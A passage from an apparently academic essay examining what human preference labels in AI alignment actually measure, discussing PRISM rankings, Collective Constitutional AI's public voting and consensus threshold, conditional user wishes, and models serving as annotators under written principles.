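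To test whether the criteria explain preferences, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new replies to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time, but only 61% of the time on the original replies, even though participants had written their criteria while looking at those replies. The two sets of replies differed too much to compare these figures directly. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria seem to capture part of what people liked but miss a good deal.

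Participants gave their criteria after ranking, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds. The six prepared criteria may also have suggested reasons that participants wouldn't have thought of themselves.

Deciding whether a reply meets a criterion also takes judgment. One parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The model GPT-5-Chat's reply got credit for affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. But its sample script left a blank for the family's belief and added that other families may believe differently, which looks more like avoiding the question.

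### Voting on principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked people directly what an AI should do. Anthropic had developed constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares replies using written principles. In 2023, the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to collect such principles from the public. The researchers chose 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own.

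The researchers used the voting patterns to divide participants into two opinion groups. They then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

The statements that made it into the final list scored at least 0.723. Some invented results show what that requires:

| Group A | Group B | Consensus | Included |
|---|---|---|---|
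| 100% | 70% | 0.70 | No |
| 90% | 80% | 0.72 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Popular principles did win, but a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group, so the smaller group could block a principle that the larger one supported unanimously. People whose views were rare in both groups could not block principles this way.

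These votes come closer than a ranking does to measuring how people think models should behave by default. But voters did not see how the principles would change actual replies. Someone might vote for an impartial AI and then find an impartial reply to a grieving nurse cold. In PRISM, what people called important correlated only weakly with what they said had guided their choices. This suggests that such mismatches could happen often, though the correlations don't measure them. A project could combine the two methods by showing people a principle together with the replies it would favor.

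The researchers also had to reword the principles for training. They changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful" so that a model could use it to compare two replies. They changed as little as possible, but the rewording turned a requirement into a comparison. If the public voted to prohibit helping people lie to the dying, the model would have to choose the reply that helps least with the lie, even if both replies help.

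Voters also judged each statement separately, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Honesty and kindness could both win voters' support easily and still call for different replies to the nurse. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tired user who asks for health advice. A chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid causing anxiety, but the best reply depends on which of these comes first, and a list of popular principles doesn't determine that.

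### By default and on request

PRISM's survey also asked participants to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed all 1,500 answers. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Of the people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular facts without "political correctness". These people would prefer different replies about a contested subject, although their answers would all be recorded as a wish for truth.

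Many of the participants' wishes for how an AI should behave were conditional. One participant wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Another wanted no abusive language unless the user expressly requested it. Others set absolute limits, such as never recommending anything illegal. A single choice between two replies can't record whether a wish is conditional. If the participant who dislikes human-sounding AI rejects a chatty reply, the label doesn't show whether they would accept the same reply for someone who had asked for company.

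Developers could recover some of this by asking the same person to compare the two replies twice, once when the user has asked for company and once when the user hasn't. If the person's choice changes, the condition matters to them. But developers can only test conditions they think of, whereas an open question lets people bring up conditions that nobody anticipated.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people made such distinctions, and the survey encouraged participants to make them by inviting them to say whether an AI should behave differently in different contexts, such as professional help and storytelling. The answers averaged only 40 words, and the authors treat them as whatever came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention honesty may have taken it for granted. The answers were also difficult to classify. Two people independently classified a tenth of them, and their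 agreement had a kappa of 0.49. The analysis is good evidence that people can hold conditional views about AI, but not that most people would state them unprompted.

### When a model supplies the label

*Constitutional AI* (2022) divided the work between people and a model. People chose the more helpful replies, and a model supplied the feedback on harm. Developers have an obvious reason to extend this, because a model can label replies faster and more cheaply than people can. What the model's label means depends on its instructions, just as it does with a human annotator. The following examples correspond to different states in a person:

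| Instruction to the model | A person who did this would be giving |
|---|---|
| Use your "overall judgement" to decide whether this reply is harmful | A verdict |
| Predict which answer Reddit readers are more likely to upvote | A second-order belief |
| Rank four replies as the Model Spec requires | A rule application |

The first two come from *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), and the third is the task of OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker. In constitutional AI, the model also applies a rule, but only one principle at a time, according to Anthropic's description, which Buyl and colleagues quote. The model could therefore compare the same replies twice and choose differently because it had drawn "be kind" the first time and "be honest" the second.

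Annotators have to use judgment even when they are given written rules. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that any annotator, human or model, has to interpret the request, decide which principles apply and settle conflicts between them. Buyl and colleagues compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human annotators and found significant discrepancies in how the models and the people used this discretion. Those models are now old, so the size of the discrepancies may have changed, but a developer who replaces people with a model can't assume that the labels will reflect the same priorities.

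Companies combine human and model annotators, but the documents cited here don't show in what proportion for current chatbots, so it is hard to say how far models have replaced people. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic still trained its models on human judgments of helpfulness and paid people to compare the results. In OpenAI's 2025 study, people expressed preferences, while models interpreted the Model Spec and proposed changes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, which could involve labeling by either people or models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that most developers still depend heavily on human feedback, but that there is little transparency about the process.

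The word "preference" fits some of these labels better than others. A model that predicts upvotes estimates what people do, and a developer can check its predictions by counting votes. A model that gives its overall judgment about harm isn't estimating any particular person's view. Coyne suggests that its answer is still evidence of how people use words like "harmful", because the model learned them from human writing. That is plausible, but this writing mixes moral arguments, jokes, laws and advertisements by people who never saw the reply being judged.

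Even if models have preferences, a model told to predict upvotes or apply a company's document hasn't been asked for its own, though some philosophers may still want to say that the preference it records belongs to it. Suppose the model labels the reply defending the nurse as "preferred" because the Spec favors a gentle tone. There may be nobody who prefers that reply, but the reward model would learn from the label exactly as it would from the schoolteacher's choice.
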